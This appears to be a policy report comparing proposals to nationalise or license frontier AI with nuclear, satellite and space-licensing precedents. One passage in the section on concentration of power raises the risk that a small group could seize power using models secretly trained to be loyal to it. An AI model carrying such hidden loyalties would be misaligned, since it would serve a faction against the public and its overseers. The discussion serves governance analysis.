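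Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership for nearly the opposite reason. They think the best models are basically commodities and may never be profitable. If the two companies fail, they propose that the government run the companies' research like a national laboratory and their computing like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated fees.

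The table shows what each proposal would probably do to the four kinds of access. The proposals leave much of this open, so several entries are inferences.

| | Single state-led project | Soft nationalisation | Outright nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a frontier cluster | Closed to everyone outside the project | Open to approved companies | Closed to the companies taken over, and perhaps to new ones |
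| Renting compute | Closed for frontier training; smaller jobs get what is left | Open, with identity checks and priority for state work | Closed if the state reserves the machines; open under Schneier and Sanders's plan |
| Using a finished model | Best models reserved at first; the public gets older ones | Mostly open; vetted users only for dangerous capabilities | The government decides |
| Inspecting a model | Closed except to cleared staff | Wider for government, perhaps narrower for academics if research is classified | Closed under secrecy; wide under Schneier and Sanders's plan |

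### Concentration of power

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a single frontier AI project is probably a bad idea, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever controlled it. Competition pushes foundries to sell their best products early and cheaply, an incentive that a monopoly project would lack. It would also have no rivals with the expertise to expose misconduct. At worst, a small group with sole use of the most capable systems could seize power, perhaps with models secretly trained to be loyal to it.

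Aschenbrenner shares this fear but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he says, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a strong argument against letting only one company have superintelligence, but a much weaker one against several companies under one government, because rivals and courts could both check each company's power.

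Supporters of a central project could try to build restraints into it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block new training runs, as well as protected channels for staff who disagree. Forethought suggests confining the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models slightly less capable than its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project would then resemble a wholesale utility, a monopoly that has to supply competing retailers. Forethought is not very hopeful about this, since a project with that much power might ignore its obligations.

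Another remedy is to share control among several governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a US-led partnership of allies. It judges that this would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company, and less prone to misuse because several parties would share the decisions. If the first AGI project might end up governing the world, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also prefers a coalition of democracies to a single state. Customers outside the coalition would still depend on its goodwill, although Forethought wants other countries to receive major benefits.

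Security arguments can lead to a duty to supply. To keep one foundry from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would help rival foundries more than almost any price rule.

### Provoking rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single American project because they expect other states to attack it. If the project produced a controllable superintelligence, China would be at America's mercy, and if the project lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Either way, China would have reason to stop the project early. It could start by spying, then escalate to secret tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers' cooling or power, missile strikes and finally a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual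 Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One reply is that ownership makes little difference to this argument. A private foundry close to superintelligence would alarm Beijing too, and the Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the NSA's ties with Anthropic as proof that Washington will override private commitments. The objection therefore applies to any attempt at a monopoly on superintelligence, public or private. Forethought adds that a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract earlier and more serious attempts, and it does not know which effect would be larger.

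The theory also depends on threats being visible. Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But sabotage does not deter a foundry that mistakes it for a software bug. They do want each side to make its readiness to attack well known, which would help but would also make every real bug look suspicious.

Their own programme is still strategic. They would track chips, prevent smuggling, guard model weights and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. They would use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from data centres that serve consumers. Most people could still use models, but researchers could lose the right to download the most dangerous ones.

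### Lost competition and innovation

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them. Under nationalisation, officials would choose the firms and the technical approaches. Thierer also rejects "soft" nationalisation, but uses the term for equity stakes and profit-sharing, so the criticism only partly covers the measures Cheng and Katzke describe.

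DeepSeek's unplanned effect on prices supports Thierer's view. Aschenbrenner also usually opposes heavy government involvement in an industry, but he makes an exception for national security. Pooling all Western compute might speed up one very large training run, though Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the gain.

Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. These could address the distribution of wealth and many ordinary harms, but a tax would not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying model weights. A security standard for all foundries might prevent this, and it could be largely compatible with Thierer's principles.

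Outright nationalisation poses an extra difficulty. A government can seize chips and weights, but much of a foundry's expertise is in its researchers' heads. Schneier and Sanders would put those researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied leave, which could work if the private laboratories had collapsed. If a competitor were still hiring, the government might buy two companies at great expense and soon lose their best researchers.

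### How long control of compute could last

All three proposals become less useful if small developers can catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run and a big one that starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. They measure each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

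loss = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ C^0.155

C is effective training compute in floating-point operations, and 1.7 is the lowest loss that any amount of compute can reach. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains increase the small developer's effective compute about 3.9-fold a year. The big developer's grows about 14-fold a year.

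At the start, both models are 0.85 above the lowest possible loss. The gap between them peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the big developer is spending about $340 million per run, but the gap has fallen to 0.09 because the big developer has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, while the small developer is still improving quickly. People who only want to run a model catch up sooner, since by the paper's estimates the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year.

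If this is right, control of large clusters gives a government only a temporary advantage, which the paper calls a "governance window". During this window, trusted organisations can study powerful models and prepare for their spread. Afterwards, a compute threshold would miss many capable models, and regulators would need to do far more monitoring or target something else, such as data and algorithms.

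The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that small developers share fully in algorithmic progress. If they got only the better hardware, the same formula would put the gap after ten years at 0.49, more than five times as large. A state that wanted to preserve its lead would therefore have reason to classify research as well as guard buildings. If it did, academics would lose access to both the ideas and the machines.

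Small differences in loss may also matter more in war than in office work. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight edge can decide contests, and that their model may fail when AI learns from its own trials or from synthetic data instead of a fixed body of human text. Both exceptions matter for security because cyberattack is a contest and developers now rely heavily on trial-and-error training.

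Evidence since then is mixed. In the paper's comparison, models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best on one benchmark, but the data on cheaply trained models were inconclusive. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, and the gap in capability scores had grown from about seven points to eight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months by October 2026.

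In these figures, followers keep pace with the leaders but don't close the gap. The figures are an imperfect test, since the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies, not from anyone with $1,000. Still, a model slightly behind the leaders can be good enough for customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. A government that took control of every American frontier cluster might thus keep a capability to itself for only several months, unless it could also persuade foreign developers not to publish their models or prevent them from doing so.

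### Reasons and predictions

Aschenbrenner describes the main claim of *The Project* as "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take control of frontier AI, whether or not it should. His argument mostly shows what a frightened government would have reason to do. Whether the government acts also depends on whether officials share that fear, have the legal power and can agree on a plan.

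Cheng and Katzke doubt that total nationalisation will happen, because the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars and have built their businesses around their foundries. A reader of their article objected that these obstacles would shrink if the government became worried enough about superintelligence. They replied that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, that the government would try milder measures in the meantime, and that it might get the control it wanted without owning anything.

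Rising training costs do not make a single project inevitable either. Forethought observes that if AGI earns more than twice its training cost, two projects can split the revenue and both survive.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards harder control: a model crossing a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on a foundry, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It treats Mythos as an early case of the first event, but the government did not take over Anthropic.

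## The nuclear precedent: from state monopoly to licensed operators

The US government has taken complete control of a new technology before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a monopoly on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Congress then let private companies in by stages, allowing them to run reactors from 1954, helping to insure them from 1957 and allowing them to own their fuel from 1964.

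| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns fissile material | The state | The state, which lends or leases it to licensed users | Private firms may own it, and from mid-1973 must own their power-reactor fuel |
| Who may run a power reactor | The state and its contractors | Private firms with a licence | No change |
| Who may see technical data | Only people with clearance, until the AEC releases it | More companies get access, and the AEC must keep reviewing what it can release | No change |
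| What foreigners can get | No fissile material and no information on industrial uses | Both, under agreements that forbid military use | Uranium enrichment as well, under long-term contracts |

### The monopoly of 1946

The 1946 Act let companies apply for a licence to use atomic energy, but not for any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. A uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this effectively ruled out private nuclear power. Congress made one exception, for research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exception set a limit based on a dangerous quantity, much as a compute threshold does.

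All information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret "restricted data" from its creation, no matter who discovered it, unless the AEC decided that publishing it was safe. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

The state owned the nuclear plants and laboratories, but the AEC hired private corporations to operate them, as the Army had done during the war (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). The joint venture that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects for AI would probably look similar.

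The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology kept American companies out of the field for longer than it kept out the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. American companies could not legally own a power reactor until 1954.

### Why Congress let companies in

By 1954, the Cold War had become an argument for private reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) finds that officials saw no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviets. They also wanted to show that atomic energy had uses besides bombs. Companies had complained to Congress that they could not develop reactors without the secret data. According to Buck, it also helped that the armed forces had enough uranium by then.

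Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could license any number of companies to run reactors. Applicants had to have a useful purpose, follow the safety rules and share technical information with the AEC. Companies under foreign control could not apply. Before issuing a commercial licence, the AEC had to ask the Attorney General whether the licence would conflict with antitrust law.

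Few companies hurried to use this freedom, because the utilities knew that reactors would cost far more than coal plants. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, nevertheless predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", the phrase Sam Altman now uses about intelligence. To encourage companies to build reactors, the AEC offered subsidies, research in its own laboratories and free use of fuel for seven years. Some Democrats thought this was too slow and wanted the government to build six reactors itself, but Congress narrowly rejected their bill in 1956.

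The next obstacle was insurance. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, which seemed too little for a serious accident near a city. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a power station it was already building unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the combined total. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. The Act gave victims a source of compensation, but its main purpose was to get reactors built, which it did by moving part of the risk away from the companies that ran them.

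The government allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel once there was a real market for it. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a large reactor at Oyster Creek, the first chosen by an American utility on purely economic grounds, according to Buck. The government also needed less fissile material for weapons, and President Johnson had cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) explained that compulsory federal ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) ended that requirement but left the AEC's regulatory powers undiminished.

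Fear of the Soviet Union was a reason both to create a state monopoly in 1946 and to end it in 1954. Anyone who predicts that competition with China will lead to state control of AI has to explain why it would not instead lead Washington to subsidise private foundries and limit their liability.

### How a reactor gets its licence

The two-step licence that came with the 1954 Act still exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC, now runs it. In outline:

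1. The company submits a safety analysis covering the site, the design and its plans for running the plant.
2. NRC staff review the application, and independent experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards may add their own opinion.
3. Opponents can contest the application at a hearing.
4. If the NRC is satisfied, it issues a construction permit, and the company builds.
5. The NRC checks that the finished plant meets its safety requirements, then licenses the company to load fuel and operate for up to 40 years, with the possibility of renewal.

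The people who operate a reactor need their own licences. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes two alternatives for licensing the reactors themselves, a one-step licence and a new route called Part 53 for reactors that differ from today's large water-cooled ones.

Two-step licensing lets construction start before every safety question has an answer, which is both its advantage and its danger. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex design that makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. In June, before the AEC had decided, Strauss told Congress that the companies had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the groundbreaking.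 Michigan's governor asked to see the committee's report, and the AEC refused. The AEC issued a conditional permit on 2 August by three votes to one.

Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's desire for visible progress outweighed the committee's doubts. Anderson responded by amending the Price-Anderson bill to make the committee's reports public and require a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. In 1974 Congress went further and split the agency into a regulator and a separate research body (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). An AI agency ordered both to promote American models and to license them would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC.

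Since then, the usual complaint has been that licensing takes too long. Contested hearings often lasted years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Under the new rule, hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and the NRC aims to finish most in about a year. Construction Owners' *NRC Finalizes Part 53 Rule, Opening Door for Faster, Cheaper Nuclear Construction* reports that regulators think Part 53 could cut design reviews to 18 months or less and halve the cost of applying. Applicants can also now use test data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments sponsored, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the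 advisory committee will focus on novel and safety-significant questions.

The NRC may miss these targets, but even an 18-month review would be too slow for a frontier model, as would a year-long price hearing. A nuclear-style licence would make more sense for a cluster or a company than for each model.

### One reactor, two regulators

An NRC licence does not determine what a nuclear plant may charge for electricity. The 1954 Act left federal, state and local authorities with their existing powers over the generation and sale of electricity. It also made reactor owners who sold electricity wholesale across state lines subject to the Federal Power Act, which regulates such sales.

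Suppose the NRC orders a utility to install a $100 million backup cooling system. The utility must comply, and it then asks the state's utility commission to add the $100 million to its rate base. If the commission agrees, customers pay over the following decades, but if it decides that the utility mismanaged the job, shareholders may bear some of the cost. In states that have opened electricity generation to competition, the NRC's order is the same, but the owner sells at the market price and has to absorb the expense.

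The reactor and its fuel are therefore regulated as strategic assets, with security rules and a ban on foreign control, while the electricity can be regulated as a utility service, which households can use without a security clearance. Congress already had this division in mind in 1946, when it allowed the AEC to sell surplus energy from its plants to utilities, provided that resale prices were reasonable.

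Under a similar arrangement for AI, the government could require Oracle to meet federal security standards at Abilene and to rent out chips on equal terms, without having to own the site.

### Small reactors and shared machines for researchers

Section 104(c) of the 1954 Act, which covers research reactors, directs the regulator to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that will protect security and the public and permit "widespread and diverse research and development". The instruction was still in force in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). A similar clause protects medical therapy. Even under the 1946 monopoly, the AEC had to distribute enough fissile material for widespread independent research, as long as no applicant received enough for a weapon.

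The NRC's *Research and Test Reactors* counts 31 such reactors in operation, most at universities. Others have shut down and are awaiting or undergoing decommissioning.

Even under minimum regulation, reactor operators take a written test every two years and an operating test every year, but the reactor's own managers write the tests and the NRC reviews them. The NRC considers the risk from radiation or theft low because these sites have little radioactive material.

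An AI law could easily copy this exemption with a compute threshold, which automatically excludes small training runs. The exemption would not help a university that wants to study how frontier models behave during training, because the university would need a frontier cluster and the exemption would only let it use a small one.

Physicists had the same difficulty with large reactors and particle accelerators, and the AEC responded by sharing them. According to Buck, it turned wartime laboratories at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley into regional research centres and backed a new one at Brookhaven, New York, which a group of universities ran. In 1960 the AEC told Congress that the laboratories' capabilities were "held in trust for the Nation as a whole" and opened them to work outside atomic energy.

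Outside scientists now generally get time on the national laboratories' machines by submitting a proposal. Expert reviewers judge its scientific merit, and successful applicants usually pay nothing if they intend to publish. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. Public compute programmes for AI researchers work much the same way.

Awarding machine time by proposal is quite different from a utility's duty to serve. An applicant with a good proposal can win time over a richer one, but nobody has a right to it, and a start-up with an ordinary commercial need would probably do badly. The system also depends on the government having a machine worth using. The AEC built some of the most powerful accelerators in the world, but private companies own the largest AI clusters.

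### The Baruch Plan and an international agency for AI

In June 1946, two months before the first Atomic Energy Act became law, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide and developed its peaceful uses. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. According to Buck, the plan's central idea of one body for development, production and control survived in the AEC.

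Later arrangements required less. Under the 1954 Act, a foreign country could get American reactors and fuel if it guaranteed to maintain safeguards and not to use the reactors or fuel for any military purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. President Eisenhower had wanted it to collect nuclear material from the great powers and allocate it to peaceful projects, but it became best known for inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Most countries have complied with the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb.

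*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a version of this bargain for chips instead of reactors. An International AI Agency would start by testing frontier models, then develop common safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Each of these chips would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check where the chips were.

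Finding a secret training run inside a known data centre is harder. In one method the paper describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the data or the model.

This system could make it easier for a company in a complying country to build a frontier cluster, because exporters would have less reason to refuse it chips. A company in any other country would lose access however well it behaved. Governments' incentive to comply also depends on having no good alternative to the controlled chips. A country that can make its own chips, smuggle them in or rent them abroad gives up little by refusing inspectors. The paper predicts that these institutions will take years or decades to build, which seems right, since the Non-Proliferation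 Treaty took effect 24 years after Baruch's speech.

### How well the analogy fits

When the AEC began work in January 1947, it inherited plants the Army had already built, so there was hardly any private industry to take over. To reach the same position in AI, the government would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

The 1954 Act is therefore a more useful model than the 1946 one. It let private companies own and run reactors, but if Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back fissile material or order a reactor to run. The AEC had to pay compensation for any damage. Congress could give a president similar powers over clusters without nationalising them first.

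Fewer companies make the key inputs for AI than for nuclear technology, which makes AI seem easier to control, but the amount of compute that is dangerous keeps changing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each of the sensitive goods on one international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The paper acknowledges that major algorithmic advances, or training spread over many sites, would weaken its case. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the compute needed for a given model falls by almost two thirds each year, with no similar fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb.

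Frontier clusters are also easy to find, and will be easier still if a training run in 2030 needs 5 gigawatts, which is possible according to the paper. It is harder to see what happens inside them. IAEA inspectors can measure a reactor's fuel and compare it with the operator's records, but a cluster training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Training also produces no equivalent of the radioactive cloud over the Pacific that the US Air Force used to detect the first Soviet bomb test.

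The most serious difference between fissile material and model weights is that weights can be copied. Fissile material is in one place at a time, so a theft leaves a gap in the accounts, and a government can try to recover what was taken. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals where they were. Congress could safely let companies own nuclear fuel in 1964 because regulators could still track it, but they could not track weights in the same way once copies had spread.

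Weights are therefore more like restricted data than like uranium. A government that followed the nuclear precedent could treat the weights of dangerous models, and perhaps the methods for training them, as secret from creation. That would end open-weight releases of such models, even if no official ever entered a data centre. The AEC moved away from this approach fairly quickly and had declassified most of its reactor literature by 1955.

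The government monopoly on atomic energy inconvenienced few civilians in 1946. Congress declared in the Atomic Energy Act that year that the effect of civilian use on society could not yet be determined. AI already has customers in most industries, and they would be affected immediately if the government reserved frontier models for itself.

A model's answers can also give those customers something dangerous, such as a working cyberattack. Nobody can build a bomb from the electricity they buy, so a utility commission can require service for everyone without consulting the NRC. A duty to serve every AI customer would need exceptions for dangerous capabilities, and someone with security expertise would have to decide which customers could have them.

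## The space precedent: a chartered company, launch licences and limits on imagery

Congress wrote both a duty to serve and a strategic purpose into the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. The Act authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global satellite system for relaying telephone calls and other messages.

AT&T, which carried nearly all international calls from the United States, had already told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build such a system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that officials objected because AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. The government wanted to reach developing countries and keep them from turning communist. Comsat was a compromise between the Defense Department, which preferred private ownership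 because it expected public ownership to take longer, and the State and Justice Departments, which wanted a public body.

### Comsat and Intelsat

Comsat was a for-profit company, but Congress decided who could own and direct it. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold at most half of the voting shares, and no other shareholder could hold more than 10%. The telephone and telegraph companies elected six of the 15 directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three.

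The Act also made Comsat a common carrier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to ensure that all authorised carriers could use the satellites on equal terms and at reasonable charges, and it could order Comsat to add capacity. If the Secretary of State advised that a link to a foreign country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require that link.

That duty mainly benefited other carriers. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (*Regulation*, 1985) calls Comsat a "carrier's carrier", and the FCC kept it from providing direct domestic service until 1982. As late as 1990, Hahn and Kroszner complained in *Lost in Space* that AT&T and the television networks could reach the international satellites only through Comsat. A compute company modelled on Comsat might similarly give every foundry an equal right to rent chips but still leave start-ups and universities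 having to buy from a foundry.

The satellites belonged to Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical data.

Votes depended on usage, so the United States started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it.

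Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to take management away from Comsat, which had run the system until then.

### How competitors got in

The economic case for a single system was that satellites are a natural monopoly because they are expensive to launch but cheap to share. Hahn and Kroszner reply that this is true only of each individual satellite. Once customers need more capacity than one satellite can carry, a different company can own the next. Intelsat's capacity grew from 150 circuits in 1965 to more than 100,000 by 1990, so the market had plenty of room for a second supplier, much as a large market for tokens has room for a second foundry.

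The 1962 Act allowed rival systems if the national interest required them. President Reagan opened the market by using this strategic exception in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984).

International satellite service opened to competition slowly. A 1985 FCC order, in the Japanese space agency's collection of space law, barred the new companies from connecting to public telephone networks, to protect Intelsat's main source of revenue. Intelsat's members also voted on whether each new system would cause it "significant economic harm". According to Hahn and Kroszner, Intelsat assumed that every circuit on a private satellite would displace roughly one of its own, but it readily approved regional systems run by its members' telephone monopolies. The first private American competitor, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988, four years after applying to the FCC. An international AI project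 with a say over outside training runs would have the same incentive to find them harmful.

By 1999 PanAmSat and Intelsat had 19 satellites each, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999). The law that followed in 2000 made Intelsat's direct access to American customers depend on its privatisation, which took place in July 2001. In *Telecommunications* (2005), a statement to Congress for the government's audit office, Hecker reports that most of the companies and experts interviewed thought foreign markets had become easier to enter. They mostly credited trade agreements and the general trend towards privatisation, and many thought the 2000 law had made little or no difference.

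It is less clear whether Intelsat's equal-treatment rules helped poor countries. Forethought argues that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut prices, and that its ban on price discrimination extended those cuts to poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. Hahn and Kroszner thought uniform pricing had supported anticompetitive prices without helping poor countries. Both may be right about different periods, since competition lowers a uniform price that a monopoly had kept high.

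### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. It emphasises how quickly Intelsat was set up. Congress passed the Comsat law in August 1962, and the founding members signed the Intelsat agreement two years later. A small group of allies could do the same for AI by signing an interim agreement and leaving the hardest questions for later. The United States would keep primary control, while its allies would get the technology and a real say.

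Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have more important military uses than communications satellites did, that governments have so far been less involved in developing it, and that America now depends more on its allies, especially for chips. Forethought's more detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

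Intelsat is weak evidence that such a monopoly would last. Its near-monopoly did not cover the armed forces, which built their own satellites, and the 1962 Act expressly allowed separate systems for "unique governmental needs". This exception did little harm to Intelsat's telephone business. An AGI monopoly with a military exception would hardly be a monopoly, but defence ministries would probably resist one without it.

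The founders also had few competitors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, and the Soviet system was small and did not arrive until 1971. In AI, by contrast, Chinese developers already publish models several months behind the frontier. In the United States, AT&T had only a plan, and the government controlled the rockets that any satellite would need. American foundries today already have working clusters, so a government would have to make them join or stop.

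Intelsat is a better model for a less ambitious project, in which allied governments jointly own a cluster and rent it out on equal terms while private companies keep building their own. The voting rules would work just as well for that project.

### Launch licences

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, requires states to authorise and continually supervise private activities in space, as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). This requirement was a compromise with the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space. The treaty also makes a state liable for damage by objects launched from its territory, which gives it a financial reason to supervise private companies properly. No comparable treaty makes governments pay for harm done by their AI companies.

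The United States at first had no agency for licensing private rocket launches. Space Services, a Texas company, needed an arms-export licence to launch a small rocket in 1982. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 put the Department of Transportation in charge, and the department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now issues the licences.

Under its 2020 rules, the FAA consults the Defense and State Departments about security and foreign policy, reviews the payload and considers the environmental effects. The company has to show that expected public casualties are no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch, and that the risk to any one person is no more than 1 in a million. It must also carry insurance or show that it can pay for the damage an accident might plausibly cause. In 1988 Congress added a layer of government cover above that insurance, much as it had for reactors. The law gives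 the FAA 180 days to decide, and one licence can cover many launches over several years.

Launch licensing is open to newcomers. The FAA doesn't consider whether the market needs another rocket company, so incumbents couldn't use that argument to keep SpaceX out. A licence also doesn't oblige a company to carry its competitors' satellites. SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb, which competes with its Starlink service, but it did so under an ordinary contract, much as SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A customer with no other way into orbit would have good reason to want a firmer guarantee of access than a contract.

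A single licence covering a series of model releases, like those available for rocket launches, would suit foundries better than a separate review of every model. The casualty limit is harder to copy because nobody can estimate the harm from releasing a new model the way engineers can estimate where the pieces of an exploding rocket will land and how many people live there.

### Satellite images and the 2020 rule

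Private imaging satellites need a separate licence, which NOAA issues under a 1992 law. For years NOAA attached permanent conditions to these licences to protect military secrets, such as limits on how sharp the images could be. NOAA thinks these conditions worked at first because American companies were often the only source of such images.

Restricting imagery through licences worked less well as other countries caught up. NOAA counted 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems in 2006. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and more than 250 additional foreign systems had started operating or were planned. American radar satellites could show details no finer than half a metre, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres.

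In 2019 NOAA proposed sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by fixed technical criteria. Companies objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk and that a list in a regulation would be too rigid. A compute threshold for AI has much the same problem, because it is based on how a company made a product rather than on what customers can already get elsewhere.

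NOAA's final rule classifies remote sensing systems by whether comparable data is available elsewhere. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), has three tiers. The right-hand column gives the AI equivalent of each.

| Tier | Satellite images | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources without a US licence, such as foreign companies, offer similar data. The company gets only basic conditions. | A foreign or unlicensed model is about as capable. The foundry may sell or publish its own. |
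| 2 | Only US licensees offer similar data. The government may order temporary limits on collecting or distributing it. | Only licensed US foundries offer similar models. The foundry must be able to suspend its model or cut off some customers. |
| 3 | Nobody offers similar data. The tier 2 conditions apply, and the government may add temporary ones. | The model has a new capability. The government may also limit it to vetted customers for a time. |

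The power to interrupt collection in tiers 2 and 3 is commonly called shutter control. The Secretary of Defense or State decides that an interruption is necessary, and the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, issues the order. A company must always be ready to comply.

The procedure favours the applicant. Commerce assigns a tier within a week of accepting a complete application and has 60 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the company can demand the licence, and Commerce must grant it within three days unless both sides agree to more time or Commerce has specific evidence that the company will not comply. For an AI model, a 60-day review would be much shorter than a nuclear-style one but would still take up half of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

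The temporary conditions in tier 3 normally last one year and can last up to three, or longer if the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks. A frontier model would usually drop to tier 1 well before the first year ended, because foreign open-weight models would have caught up. Even in cyber capabilities, where open-weight models lag further behind, special limits on a model like Mythos would expire fairly soon.

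Deciding when a foreign model has caught up would be difficult. The imagery rule treats two sets of data as substantially the same if one is a market substitute for the other, and officials can compare their resolution in metres. But two AI models can have the same average benchmark score even if only one can help design a virus. An AI regulator would therefore have to assign tiers to particular capabilities instead of whole models.

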